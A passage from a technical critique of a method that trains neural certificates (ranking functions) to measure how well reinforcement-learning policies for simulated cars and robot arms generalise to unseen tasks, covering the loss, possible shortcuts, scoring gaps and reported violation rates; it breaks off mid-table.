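The workshop version states its theorem as an "if and only if": a certificate exists exactly when the policies solve all their tasks. For the converse direction, Subramanian and colleagues take any decreasing sequence of positive numbers $x_0 > x_1 > x_2 > \cdots$ and spread the values of task $i$ evenly between $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$. If the run for task $i$ has $l_i$ steps, its state after $j$ steps gets the value

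$$x_{i+1} + (x_i - x_{i+1})\,\frac{l_i - j}{l_i}.$$

All other states get 0.

As printed, this does not quite work. The goal of task $i$ gets the value $x_{i+1}$, and so does the start of task $i + 1$, but condition 3 requires a strict fall. Leaving a gap solves the problem. Let task $i$ end at the midpoint $m_i = (x_i + x_{i+1})/2$ and use

$$C(s_{i,j}, i) = m_i + (x_i - m_i)\,\frac{l_i - j}{l_i}.$$

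With $x_0 = 2$ and $x_1 = 1$, the corridor run for task 0 then has the values 2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5, and task 1 starts at 1. The value 0 for all other states is also a minor error, because the workshop definition requires positive values everywhere, but any positive number would work. In the 2026 version, unsafe states can have the value −1.

The repaired construction gives a certificate for any set of successful runs that has one run per task, each produced by a fixed policy. Some other successful demonstrations have no certificate. The corridor run 5, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 reaches the goal, but its loop rules out a certificate, just as a loop does for a policy that gets stuck. A planner can produce such a run, but a fixed policy would repeat the loop forever. A certificate is also impossible when two demonstrations of the same task move between the same two states in opposite directions.

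For a finite set of successful demonstrations, such loops are the only obstacle. If the moves before the goal contain no loop within any task, one can score each state by the longest chain of demonstrated moves still available from it. This score falls by at least 1 with every move, and rescaling it for each task places the tasks' scores one below another. In a car's continuous state space, two runs will rarely pass through exactly the same states, but they may pass close to each other in opposite directions. The certificate then has to change steeply over a short distance.

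The construction does not depend on how the tasks are related. It works just as well after shuffling the parking tasks or replacing them with unrelated tasks in the same environment. The existence of a certificate is therefore not evidence that the tasks form a family or that one policy could learn to solve them all.

### The price of ordering the tasks

Condition 3 restricts the values of a certificate severely. Neither version of the paper works out how severely, but the calculation is short. Let $n_i$ be the number of steps in the longest demonstration of task $i$, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the values at its start and at its goal. Condition 2 gives $a_i > b_i + n_i\varepsilon_i$, and condition 3 gives $b_i > a_{i+1}$. Chaining these together over $N$ tasks gives

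$$a_0 > n_0\varepsilon_0 + a_1 > n_0\varepsilon_0 + n_1\varepsilon_1 + a_2 > \cdots$$

and, since no value on the way may be negative,

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} n_i\,\varepsilon_i < a_0.$$

The first starting value must be at least the sum of the decreases required at every step of every task. If all tasks have the same margin $\varepsilon$ and each takes at least one step, there can be at most $a_0/\varepsilon$ tasks, so no certificate with a fixed margin can cover an infinite family.

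Distance to the goal, the natural certificate for the corridor, already fails at the second task. The goal of task 0 has value 0 and the start of task 1 has value 6. One can repair it by adding a constant $c_i$ to all the values of task $i$, so that $C(x, i) = x + c_i$. Condition 3 then requires

$$c_i > c_{i+1} + 6 + i.$$

For twenty tasks, the smallest possible last constant is 0, and adding up the nineteen inequalities gives

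$$c_0 > 6 + 7 + \cdots + 24 = 285.$$

The first state of task 0 is five steps from the goal and has a value above 290.

This creates a problem when training covers only the first few tasks. Suppose a developer fits a corridor certificate to tasks 0 to 4 and intends to test policies on tasks 5 to 19. If the goal of task 4 has a value of 0, the five training tasks need a first constant only just over 30. Such a function satisfies every condition on the demonstrations, but the start of task 5 would need a value below 0, which condition 1 forbids. To leave room for the fifteen test tasks with the same falls, the goal of task 4 must have a value above 255, but nothing in the demonstrations requires this.

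The car experiments use the same split of tasks. If each successful drive took 20 steps, the certificate's value at the last training goal would have to exceed 300 times the margin. Otherwise, even a policy that solved all fifteen new tasks would have to violate at least one condition.

Letting the margin shrink avoids the limit on the number of tasks. With $\varepsilon_i = 2^{-i}$ in the corridor, the sum over the endless family is

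$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \frac{5+i}{2^i} = 12,$$

so any first value above 12 is enough. But the margin is below 0.001 by task 10 and about 0.000002 by task 19. A neural network would have to be extremely accurate for anyone to tell such a fall from an error.

### Stages of one job and separate tasks

For the tower, the tasks must be done in order. The arm can't pick up the second box until it has moved the first, and each task starts where the previous one ended. Condition 3 is useful here because it joins the separate proofs into one. The value falls during each task and again at each handover, so the total number of steps over all the tasks is less than $a_0/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest margin.

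The experiments fit this description less well. GenRL's version of a tower task has two stages, placing the box and then returning to the next box in the source tower, so one task ends where the next begins. A reach-avoid task has only one goal, and the state in the certificate experiments is only the position of the arm's tip. The tip finishes one task at the target tower and starts the next at the source tower, and the bound does not cover the trip back.

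For the car with shifted starts, the tasks are ordered only by convention. The simulator places the car at a new start for each task, so the car can attempt task 1 without completing task 0. Numbering a finite set of tasks from the farthest start to the nearest would also work, and in the corridor the first value would still have to exceed 290, because the sum does not depend on the order.

Condition 3 also makes the values hard to interpret as the amount of work left. The start of corridor task 19 is 24 steps from the goal, yet it must have a lower value than the goal of task 0, where no work remains. Position 5 is five steps from the goal in both task 0 and task 1, but

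$$C(5, 0) > C(0, 0) > C(6, 1) > C(5, 1).$$

A lower value means less remaining work only within a single task.

*Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lexicographic ranking function, one of several ways to handle a job in stages without requiring a single number to fall throughout. The function is a list of numbers that never go below zero. At every step one number falls, those before it stay the same, and those after it may change in any way. For twenty corridor tasks, the pair $(19 - i,\; x)$ works. The second number falls during a task. At a handover the first number falls by 1, so the second can rise to the next starting distance. The largest number in any pair is 24, compared with more than 290 for a single falling value.

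Another option is a multiphase ranking function, which has a separate number for each stage. Li and colleagues give the example of a loop that subtracts $y$ from $x$ and then adds 1 to $y$ while $x$ is positive. If $y$ starts at −3, $x$ rises at first, so $x$ alone does not show progress. But $-y$ falls on every pass, and once it is negative, $x$ falls until the loop stops.

A count of the remaining tasks must start at a finite number, so it cannot cover an endless family. *Sound and Complete Witnesses for Template-based Verification of LTL Properties* (Chatterjee, Goharshady, Žikelić and colleagues, 2024) uses a Büchi ranking function to prove that a run visits a chosen set of states infinitely often. The function's value must fall by at least 1 at each step outside the set, but it may rise to any level after a visit. If the set contains the goals of all the corridor tasks, the distance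 to the current goal is a suitable function. Its value falls from 5 to 0, jumps to 6, falls to 0, jumps to 7, and so on forever, with a margin of 1. Proving that a policy completes an endless sequence of tasks therefore does not require condition 3.

Values from separate tasks do not need to be compared. For example, *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) applies a condition within each task to heuristics, which planning programs use to estimate how far a state is from the goal. Every state that still needs work must have at least one possible next state with a lower value, and the goal must be reachable from every such lower-value state. Unlike a certificate for a policy, this condition requires only that a good move exists, and a search program then has to choose it.

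One can also drop the task number for some of the car families. If the start and the goal shift together and there is no obstacle, every task is the same drive in a different place. A function of the car's position relative to the goal, its orientation and its velocity can then score all of them on one scale.

A car's position relative to its goal is not enough when there is a fixed obstacle, because two cars with the same relative position may have the obstacle in different places. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) study when relative coordinates are enough for a barrier function, a certificate that shows a vehicle can stay clear of obstacles but not that it will reach its goal. They train one network in coordinates relative to a single obstacle and reuse it for every obstacle on a map. The reuse is valid if the coordinates determine how they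 will change under each action, or at least determine the range of any missing information.

Bhave and Khound's simulated aircraft can brake with its engine when it approaches an obstacle from above, but from below it can only cut the thrust and let gravity slow it. Coordinates that omit the obstacle's direction treat these two situations alike, and the aircraft flew into obstacles when it used them. They tested their conditions on samples, so even for the better coordinates they have statistical evidence, not a proof over the whole region. For the car, relative coordinates would have to include the obstacle's position as well as the goal's.

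## Training a neural network to be the certificate

Designing relative coordinates takes insight into each task family. Subramanian and colleagues avoid this work by giving a neural network the raw state and the task number, then training it until its output behaves like a certificate. Training adjusts the network's weights, the thousands of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss that measures how badly the output breaks the certificate conditions on the demonstrations.

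### The training runs

The demonstrations come from the first five tasks in the car family and the first four in each of two robot-arm families. A planner samples many runs on each task and labels them as successes or failures. The only failures in the training set are collisions. Subramanian and colleagues leave out runs that stay safe but do not reach the goal, because they might have reached it if they had continued longer.

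This is a good reason not to label the whole run a failure. But without these runs, the training data contain no car that circles, stalls or gives up, which are the failures the decrease condition is supposed to detect.

In the workshop version, the demonstrations could also come from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Subramanian and colleagues usually found fewer violations for a policy when the certificate was trained on that policy's own runs rather than a planner's. They attribute this to the certificate having learned that policy's particular patterns, which makes it unreliable for comparing policies. The 2026 version uses only planner runs and one certificate per family for all policies. This requires a planner that can solve the training tasks, and the paper lists the method's dependence on good demonstrations as a limitation.

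### The loss

Let $s_0, \ldots, s_l$ be a demonstration of task $i$, ending at the first state that is either in the goal region or unsafe. With the task number dropped from the states, Subramanian and colleagues give this run the loss

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\lambda_{\text{safe}} \sum_{s_j \text{ safe}} \max\{0,\, -C(s_j, i)\} \\
+\;& \sum_{s_j,\, s_{j+1} \text{ safe}} \max\{0,\, C(s_{j+1}, i) + \varepsilon_i - C(s_j, i)\} \\
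+\;& \sum_{\text{starts } t \text{ of task } i+1} \max\{0,\, C(t, i+1) + \varepsilon_i - C(s_l, i)\} \quad \text{(if } s_l \text{ is a goal state)} \\
+\;& \lambda_{\text{unsafe}} \sum_{s_j \text{ unsafe}} \max\{0,\, C(s_j, i)\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The four lines correspond to the floor, the fall within a task, the fall between tasks, and the negative values at unsafe states. The weights $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{unsafe}}$ set how heavily the first and last lines count. The total loss is the sum over all demonstrations.

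The second line penalizes steps in which the value falls by less than $\varepsilon_i$. If the value falls by at least $\varepsilon_i$, the expression after the comma is zero or negative and the step adds nothing to the loss. Otherwise the step adds the amount by which the fall was too small. This is called a hinge loss because its graph is flat up to a point and then bends upwards. A fall of ten times $\varepsilon_i$ is no better than a fall of exactly $\varepsilon_i$, so the network doesn't have to learn the number of steps left. Giacobbe and colleagues used the same loss term for computer programs.

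Consider a shorter corridor in which the run for task 0 visits positions 3, 2, 1 and 0, and task 1 starts at position 4. The margin is 0.5. Suppose a half-trained network assigns the values 2.0, 2.4, 1.0 and 0.7 to the four states of task 0, and 0.9 to the start of task 1.

| Comparison | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Position 3 to position 2 | 2.4 + 0.5 − 2.0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Position 2 to position 1 | 1.0 + 0.5 − 2.4 = −0.9 | 0 |
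| Position 1 to position 0 | 0.7 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Goal of task 0 to start of task 1 | 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

The loss is 1.8. The first step adds a lot because the value rises, and the third adds a little because the value falls by only 0.3. The other two lines are zero because no value is negative and there are no unsafe states.

Training then changes the weights to reduce the loss. If each value could move independently by 0.1, position 3 would go up to 2.1, position 2 down to 2.3, position 1 up to 1.1 and the start of task 1 down to 0.8. The goal's value would stay at 0.7, because the last step pushes it down and the comparison with task 1 pushes it up equally hard. The new loss would be 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.4. In a real network all values depend on the same weights, so correcting one also moves the others.

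The third line is empty for the last training task because there are no demonstrations of the task after it, so the loss does not leave room for the values of the test tasks.

Neither version of the paper reports the margins $\varepsilon_i$ or the two weights, although both list settings such as the learning rate. Without the margins, a reader cannot tell how far the certificate's value had to fall to count as progress. The weights matter whenever the network cannot satisfy all the loss terms at once. A collision run contains a single unsafe state and perhaps a dozen safe ones, so unless $\lambda_{\text{unsafe}}$ is large, a wrong sign at the collision may add little to the loss compared with the rest of the run.

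No function can meet the formal definition on a run that ends in a collision, but the loss on such a run can still be zero, because the second line of the loss compares only pairs of safe states and so skips the step into the obstacle. The loss still requires the function's value to fall at every earlier step. Training therefore pushes the network to output steadily falling values, which indicate progress, while the car is heading for the obstacle. If the network does the same on unseen tasks, a car that turns too late at step 6 and crashes at step 14 will produce no violation until step 14, and the developer will learn no more than the recording already shows.

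### What a loss of zero means

If the loss is exactly zero, the first three conditions hold on the sampled runs, apart from the trivial difference between a fall of at least the margin and one of more than the margin. The fourth condition is weaker in the loss than in the definition. A value of exactly 0 at an unsafe state adds nothing to the loss, but the definition requires a negative value. More seriously, the definition covers every unsafe state, but each collision run supplies only one. If all the sampled collisions hit the front of the obstacle, the network could still give positive values to unsafe states at the back.

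Training may also stop before the loss reaches zero. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which trains ranking functions to prove properties of systems, continues until the loss is exactly zero, because any remaining loss means that the training data contain a counterexample. A solver then checks the full state space. Subramanian and colleagues train until the loss converges, and in the workshop version they take a curve that drops and levels off as a sign of success. But a curve can level off above zero, in which case the network violates the conditions on some demonstrations, and some violations on new tasks may come from the certificate rather than the policy. Counting violations on the successful demonstrations alone would give an idea of how many.

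Learned certificates have long faced a gap between the states sampled in training and all possible states. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained three networks together: a policy, a barrier function for safety, and a Lyapunov-like function that decreases towards the goal. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey of the field, describes this joint search for a policy and its proof as what distinguishes certificate methods from most reinforcement learning. The certificate conditions can even replace the reward as the training signal. In Subramanian and colleagues' method, the certificate does not influence the policies and only scores them after they are trained.

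Jin and colleagues used a barrier function for safety and a separate function for arrival, whose value falls as the system approaches the goal. When they trained a policy to balance a pole on a cart using only the arrival function, all five plotted runs approached the goal, but four passed through the unsafe region. With the barrier function added, the policy stayed out of that region.

Jin and colleagues wanted to minimise a loss that takes the worst violation over all states, so a value of zero would prove that no state violates the conditions. Computing this loss took too much computation, so they replaced it with averages over 500 sampled states from each relevant set. As printed, their formula averages first and then applies the hinge, so states that satisfy a condition can cancel out violations at other states. For example, if a function must be at most 0 at two states but has the values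 −3 and 2, the average is −0.5 and the loss is zero. Subramanian and colleagues prevent this cancellation by applying the hinge at each state separately.

Jin and colleagues acknowledged that a low loss on samples is not a proof, and they added a check on a grid of points. This check works if the function cannot change much between neighbouring points. But for a simplified drone with six state variables, a grid of 500 points has fewer than three values per variable. Their tolerance of 0.0001 could cover gaps that wide only if the function were almost flat, so the proof for the drone is doubtful.

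### A network with memory

Subramanian and colleagues use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps an internal memory between steps. At each step it receives the current state and the task number and outputs a value. Each training sequence joins one run of every training task, in order from task 0.

The networks are small. Reacher is a two-joint arm that moves in a plane, and Fetch-Reach is a seven-joint arm that moves its tip in three dimensions.

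| Setting | Car and Reacher | Fetch-Reach |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM layers | 2 | 3 |
| Units per layer | 32 | 64 |
| Sequence length | 20 | 50 |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 |

With a standard LSTM design, this gives about 13,000 weights for the car and 85,000 for Fetch-Reach. All the networks use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001. Training randomly switches off a fifth of the units at a time to discourage memorisation, and limits the size of each weight update.

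Subramanian and colleagues chose an LSTM because runs are ordered sequences, and they expected it to capture how states depend on one another within a run and from task to task. But a certificate depends only on the current state and the task number, so the network needs no memory if the state is complete. Memory could help when the recorded state leaves something out. In Reacher, for example, the position of the arm's tip does not show whether the arm is carrying a box or returning for the next one.

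The output layer differs between the versions with and without obstacles. Without obstacles, it is a ReLU, which computes $\max\{0, z\}$ from its input $z$, so the output is never negative and the floor holds automatically. But an output of 0 cannot fall further, so if it reaches 0 before the policy reaches the goal, every remaining step is a violation, even if the policy is driving well.

Training has trouble correcting this. When $z$ is below zero at both ends of a step, a small change in the weights leaves both outputs at 0, so the loss provides no gradient for updating them. Jin and colleagues also made their goal function non-negative, but by summing the squares of several outputs. That sum is 0 only where every output is 0, which makes large flat regions much less likely.

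When there are obstacles, the value must be negative at unsafe states, but a ReLU cannot output negative values. Subramanian and colleagues therefore leave the output unrestricted in this version, so the network has to learn the lower bound from the first line of the loss.

### Low loss without measuring progress

A network can reach a low loss on the demonstrations in ways that have little to do with progress towards the goal. Neither version of the paper discusses this, but two such shortcuts follow from the loss and the data.

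An LSTM could use its memory to count down, lowering its output by a fixed amount at every step whatever the car is doing. If the countdown starts high enough and continues from one task to the next, it meets the floor and both fall conditions on every successful demonstration. The corridor policy that turns back at position 3 produces the run 5, 4, 3, 4, 3. A function of the state alone cannot keep falling around this loop, but the LSTM can output 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, which shows no violation even though the policy never reaches the goal.

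Researchers have met this problem when training models to estimate progress from video. *ReWiND* (2025) trains a network to estimate from a video how far a robot has got with its task. If the network received the position of every frame, it could read the progress from these positions instead of the images, so the method marks only the first frame. De Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023), in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, found that existing methods did no better on realistic videos than counting frames. The same methods did use the images on an artificial dataset in which the images directly showed the progress. Whether a network learns to count frames instead of using the images therefore depends on the data.

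The reported results show that the trained certificates were not pure clocks. A clock that always falls would have a violation rate of 0% on every obstacle-free run, but the workshop version reports rates as far apart as 4.83% and 92.93%.

These rates could also come from a network that only counts time steps. Suppose its value starts each task at 12, falls by 1 per step until it reaches 0, and then stays there. A policy that arrives in 10 steps has no violations. A policy that never arrives uses all 30 steps of the episode, and 18 are violations, a rate of 60%. This countdown separates good policies from bad ones without any information about where the car is. These networks could plausibly learn it, because a ReLU output cannot fall below 0 and each LSTM unit can only output numbers between −1 and 1, so any countdown must eventually level off.

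One control would be to score the policies by elapsed time alone and see whether the trained certificate ranks them any better. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind for reward models, in which progress at step $t$ of a run of length $T$ is $t/T$ for successful and unsuccessful runs alike. De Boer and colleagues likewise recommend frame counting as a standard comparison. An even simpler test is to feed the certificate a run in which the car stands still and check whether the certificate's value keeps falling, which would mean the network is counting time steps.

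The second shortcut needs no memory. In the car family where both the start and the goal shift left by one unit, each drive goes from a lower start to an upper goal. Suppose the car's vertical coordinate $y$ rises by a similar amount at every step of every demonstration. Then the function

$$C(s, i) = K_i - y,$$

with suitable constants $K_i$, satisfies the floor and both fall conditions on all of them. It ignores the horizontal coordinate entirely, so it does not register that the goal has moved.

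A policy that has failed to generalise might, on task 9, still drive to the goal of task 4, five units too far to the right. On the way up, the certificate's values fall as they would on a correct drive. Violations appear only if the car then stops or turns back, or if it drives on so far that the value drops below zero. Replacing the LSTM with a network without memory would prevent the countdown but not this problem, because $y$ is part of the state. Collision runs may not help either, since $y$ also rises when a car hits the obstacle on its way up. A trained network might well use the horizontal coordinate, but the loss does little to encourage this unless some demonstrations require it.

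Both shortcuts work because no term in the loss penalises a value for falling when the policy is making no progress. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes the same weakness in robot progress models trained on successful runs with elapsed time as the measure of progress. These models may predict rising progress while the robot stalls or loses ground. Repeating or reversing demonstration frames creates artificial stalls and setbacks, but it cannot produce failure states absent from the demonstrations. *TimeRewarder* (2025) also warns that a model trained only on successes can misjudge new runs, but it gives some contrary evidence. When its model was applied to policies in training, the failed runs departed visibly from the pattern of the successful ones.

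Training the certificate on stalled runs requires an additional loss term that works in the opposite direction, because the existing loss would require the value to fall along those runs too. *ProgressFlip* (2026) uses such a term for robot tasks. It applies a one-sided hinge to pairs of observations from failed segments, pushing the estimated progress below a small negative number. The hinge does not specify how far below, because a failure shows that the robot made no progress but not how much progress it lost.

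A similar term for the certificate could be $\max\{0, C(s_j, i) - C(s_{j+1}, i)\}$ at every stalled step, which is zero unless the value falls. It would also avoid the objection that an unfinished run might still have succeeded, because the label would apply to single steps instead of the whole run. The planner could supply these labels by computing how many steps it needs to reach the goal from each state and marking a step as stalled if it does not reduce that number. A certificate that only counts down would then add to the loss at every stalled step of a circling run.

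## Counting violations on unseen tasks: the procedure and the results

Once training ends, the certificate's weights stay fixed and the same network scores every policy in the comparison. In the 2026 paper, Subramanian and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Choose test tasks from the family for which the certificate had no demonstrations.
2. Run each policy on each test task, and feed the states of the run and the task number to the certificate.
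3. For each of the four conditions, count the states at which it fails.
4. If the run enters an unsafe state, count every step after that as a violation.
5. Add up the violations over all test tasks and divide by the number of states to get the violation rate.
6. Compare the rates, and conclude that policies with lower rates generalise better.

In the workshop version, which has no unsafe states, Subramanian and colleagues count only failures of the two decrease conditions and measure the rate over pairs of successive states.

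### A run scored by hand

Suppose position 8 in the corridor is unsafe and a policy attempts task 2, which starts at position 7. The policy moves to position 5, turns back and enters position 8, where it stays until the episode ends. The recording has ten states, and the certificate's margin is 0.5.

| State | Position | Value | Change to next value | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7.1 | −0.3 | Only if the margin applies |
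| 2 | 6 | 6.8 | −1.6 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 5.2 | +1.6 | Yes, the value rises |
| 4 | 6 | 6.8 | +0.3 | Yes, the value rises |
| 5 | 7 | 7.1 | −7.9 | Yes, the next value is negative |
| 6 | 8 | −0.8 | 0 | No, an unsafe state should be negative |
| 7 to 10 | 8 | −0.8 | 0 | Yes, by the collision rule |

Without the margin, seven violations occur in ten states, a rate of 70%. With the margin, the first step also fails, raising the rate to 80%. The crash passes because the certificate correctly gives it a negative value and the collision rule covers only later steps. If the recording stopped at the crash, the rate would be three out of six, or 50%.

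Neither version of the paper makes clear which of these rates is right. The definition of a certificate includes the margin, but in the workshop version Subramanian and colleagues describe a violation as a point where the value fails to decrease, which suggests that any decrease is enough, however small. The 2026 paper assumes that a run ends as soon as it enters an unsafe state. There would then be no later steps to count, so the scoring presumably fills in the rest of the episode.

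### Other gaps in the procedure

The violation rate of a successful run is similarly uncertain because it can depend on when the recording stops. If a policy reaches the goal at the tenth state with three violations, its rate is 30% if the recording stops there, but 10% if the recording continues to 30 states and the later ones count as passes.

Adding up violations before dividing also gives long runs more weight. Suppose a policy solves ten tasks in ten states each with no violations, and fails five tasks with 30 states each, every one a violation. The pooled rate is 150 out of 250, or 60%, but the average of the fifteen separate rates is only 33%. The formula for the total appears to pool the runs, but Subramanian and colleagues describe the denominator as the number of states in "the trajectory", which could mean a separate rate for each run.

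One state can also break two conditions. If a safe state has a negative value and the next state's value is higher, it breaks both the floor and the decrease condition. The procedure counts violations of each condition separately, so such a state could count twice, and a rate could in principle exceed 100%.

Condition 3 is harder to score, because a policy that never reaches the goal has no goal state to compare with the start of the next task. The printed formula skips such runs, so a policy that solves no tasks would not be checked between tasks, while one that solves all fifteen would be checked fourteen times. If the latter took ten steps per task and failed all fourteen checks, its violation rate would be about 8.5%. The best policies have lower reported rates than this, so all their remaining violations could come from the checks between tasks, where the certificate may not have left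 enough room for the test tasks' values.

The workshop plots show training and test tasks in one continuous sequence, like the sequences used to train the certificate. If the scoring works the same way, the network's memory at the start of task 5 depends on how the policy drove on tasks 0 to 4, so poor driving on a training task could change the score on an unseen one.

### Environments and repetitions

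The experiments use four simulated environments. Car2D is a simplified car whose state contains only its two position coordinates.

| | Car | Car2D | Reacher | Fetch-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Steps per episode | 30 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Training tasks | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Unseen tasks | 15 | 15 | 6 | 6 |

Another draft of the paper by Subramanian and colleagues contains twelve comparisons. Six are for the Car, which has three task families (the start moves, the goal moves, or both move), each with and without an obstacle. Three are for Car2D, which has the same families, but only with an obstacle. Two are for Fetch-Reach, which has one family, with and without an obstacle, and one is for Reacher. In Fetch-Reach, the goal moves from task to task in this draft and the workshop version, but in the 2026 paper the start moves and the goal stays fixed.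 The workshop figures for Fetch-Reach may therefore describe a different family from the 2026 paper's.

Subramanian and colleagues train all algorithms on the same tasks and test them on the same unseen ones. They repeat each experiment ten times and plot the mean violation rate.

The paper does not explain what changes between repetitions, although something must, because the dynamics are deterministic. If each repetition retrained the policy, the spread measures how reliable the algorithm is, but if each only drew new starts, it measures how one trained policy copes with small changes. The error bars are also ambiguous, because they are described as the variance in the main text but as the range from lowest to highest in an appendix caption.

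In either case, the bars leave out variation between training runs of the certificate. Two certificates trained on the same demonstrations from different initial weights could agree on tasks 0 to 4 and differ on task 15. Each family has only one certificate, so the results don't show how much the ranking would change with another.

### The algorithms

The 2026 paper compares ten algorithms, counting the variants of ARS separately. MAML and HER are new since the workshop version.

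| Algorithm | How it works |
|---|---|
| ARS (augmented random search) | Tries random changes to the policy's weights and moves towards those that raise the reward |
| ARS with reward aggregation | Does the same with the rewards of several training tasks combined |
| ARS with goal conditioning | Gives the policy the goal as an extra input |
| PPO (proximal policy optimisation) | Improves the policy by gradient steps, limiting how much each step can change it |
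| PSMP | Learns a small state-machine program, here with at most two modes |
| GenRL | Learns a rule that turns each task's policy into the next task's policy |
| MAML | Looks for initial weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task |
| VariBAD | Estimates which task it faces from what happens during the run |
| C-Learning | Learns how likely the policy is to reach a goal within a given number of steps |
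| HER (hindsight experience replay) | Reuses failed practice runs by treating the places they reached as goals |

Separating plain ARS and PPO from GenRL is not a demanding test of a certificate. GenRL produces a different policy for each task, while plain ARS and PPO seem to see only the car's state, since goal conditioning is a separate variant of ARS. That state does not include the goal, so when only the goal moves, a policy that sees nothing else drives the same route from the same start on all fifteen tasks. It can solve several of them only if that route happens to cross several goals.

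MAML also runs with an unusual setting of zero inner-loop steps, so it does not adapt to each task. This keeps the test zero-shot but removes the step for which MAML prepares its initial weights. Without that step, MAML is close to ordinary training on several tasks at once, so a poor result here is weak evidence about MAML as people normally use it.

The researchers classify the meta-learning methods, MAML and VariBAD, in two ways. The certificate papers describe VariBAD as capable of zero-shot generalisation, but *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) says that meta-learning methods do not generalise zero-shot because they need a small amount of new experience. VariBAD falls between these descriptions because it needs no retraining but gathers information about the task while it acts.

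PSMP has an advantage over the other methods because, as Subramanian and colleagues pointed out in the GenRL paper, it plans with known dynamics, whereas reinforcement learning has to discover them by trial and error. However, PSMP learns one policy for all tasks, which limits how well it can adapt to each.

GenRL is no longer the strongest method of its kind. It trains on rewards from all tasks at once, and these become noisy and conflicting as the number of tasks grows. In DIBS, a newer method by Subramanian and colleagues, a separate teacher policy first learns each training task, and GenRL's rule then learns to imitate the teachers. They report zero-shot generalisation 6.19 times better than GenRL's. Their unseen tasks lie between the first and last training tasks, while the certificate experiments test on tasks beyond the last one, so the improvement may not carry over. DIBS would still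 be a useful new test case for a certificate, since its violation rate should be lower than GenRL's wherever it solves more tasks.

### The reported violation rates

The clearest figures come from the workshop version. They range from a policy that passed all fifteen unseen tasks, with a violation rate of 4.83%, to one that passed none, with a rate of 92.93%.

Subramanian and colleagues also plot the certificate's values along whole sequences of tasks and report three more violation rates. The rate is 4.56% for GenRL on the car, 3.57% for VariBAD on Reacher, and 26.81% for a policy on Fetch-Reach whose algorithm the text does not name.

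These three rates cover all the steps shown, including those on training tasks, so they probably understate the violation rates on unseen tasks. If all runs were equally long and all violations fell on unseen tasks, the rates on those tasks would be about 6.1% for GenRL, 6.0% for VariBAD and 44.7% for the Fetch-Reach policy. The adjustment is largest for the two arms because four of their ten tasks are training tasks.

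Subramanian and colleagues take the Fetch-Reach rate of 26.81% as a sign that the policy struggled to generalise, and they think the convergence of the certificate's training loss confirms this. But the loss covers only the training tasks, so the rate could come from a bad policy, a bad certificate or both. Counting how often the policy reached its goals would help separate these explanations, but the text gives no such count for this example.

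The 2026 paper presents violation rates as bar charts, with the number of solved tasks above each bar. Without obstacles, GenRL and VariBAD consistently had low rates. With obstacles, most algorithms solved few tasks and had high violation rates, above 90% in some runs. The simpler Car2D was no easier, which Subramanian and colleagues take as evidence that the difficulty comes from the obstacles rather than the car's complicated steering. ARS and PPO did badly in every experiment.

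The low numbers of solved tasks support the conclusion that obstacles make generalisation harder. The violation rates are weaker evidence, because the collision rule applies only when there is an obstacle. A car that crashes at step 3 of 30 gets a violation rate of at least 90% from that rule alone, whatever the certificate's values. A car that crashes at step 25 gets only about 17% from it, although both cars fail the task.

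A rate above 90% can therefore mean that a car crashed almost immediately or that the certificate rejected nearly every step before a later crash. These faults would need different repairs. Subramanian writes that violations can reveal whether a failure comes from poor progress within a task, poor transfer between tasks or unsafe behaviour. A single percentage combines all three, and neither version of the paper gives separate rates.

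### Whose runs train the certificate

The workshop version plots two bars for each algorithm, one for a certificate trained on a planner's runs and one for a certificate trained on the algorithm's own runs. The planner-trained certificates usually gave higher violation rates, as Subramanian and colleagues expected, because they use the planner's runs as the ideal and count each departure from them as a fault in the policy.

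A policy that departs from the planner's route is not necessarily faulty. Suppose the certificate measures progress only by the car's vertical coordinate, which works on the planner's diagonal routes. Another policy drives sideways for eight steps and then straight up for twelve. It reaches the goal safely, but the eight sideways steps count as violations, a rate of 40%. A certificate trained on this policy's own runs could give it a rate of zero.

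If only the source of the demonstrations changes, and not the policy or its tasks, a difference in the violation rate does not reflect how well the policy generalises. The rate therefore partly measures how closely a policy resembles the demonstrator. We cannot tell from the workshop results how large this part is, because a certificate trained on an algorithm's own runs may also miss real failures.

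A star on some of the bars for certificates trained on the algorithm's own runs means that the algorithm had not learned to solve all the training tasks. In these cases there were too few good runs to train a certificate, and Subramanian and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise. That verdict may well be right, but it is based on the algorithm's performance on the training tasks rather than on a certificate.

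The 2026 paper uses one planner-trained certificate for all algorithms, which holds them to the same standard but favours policies that drive like the planner. PSMP could benefit, because its programs learn from runs that an optimiser finds using the known rule of motion, and these runs may resemble the planner's.

One could measure the bias directly by collecting successful runs from several policies and planners and scoring them with the same certificate. Since every run reaches its goal safely, large differences in violation rates between the policies and planners would have to come from driving style or from errors in the certificate. Training the certificate on demonstrations from several planners might reduce the bias.

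### How strong is the correlation?

Subramanian and colleagues conclude in both versions that low violation rates correlate strongly with good generalisation. Neither version gives a correlation coefficient or a statistical test. They base the claim on comparing the height of each bar with the number of solved tasks above it.

A coefficient would not settle the matter by itself, because a few very good and very bad policies can produce a strong correlation even if the certificate ranks similar policies wrongly. Here is an invented example with six policies:

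| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
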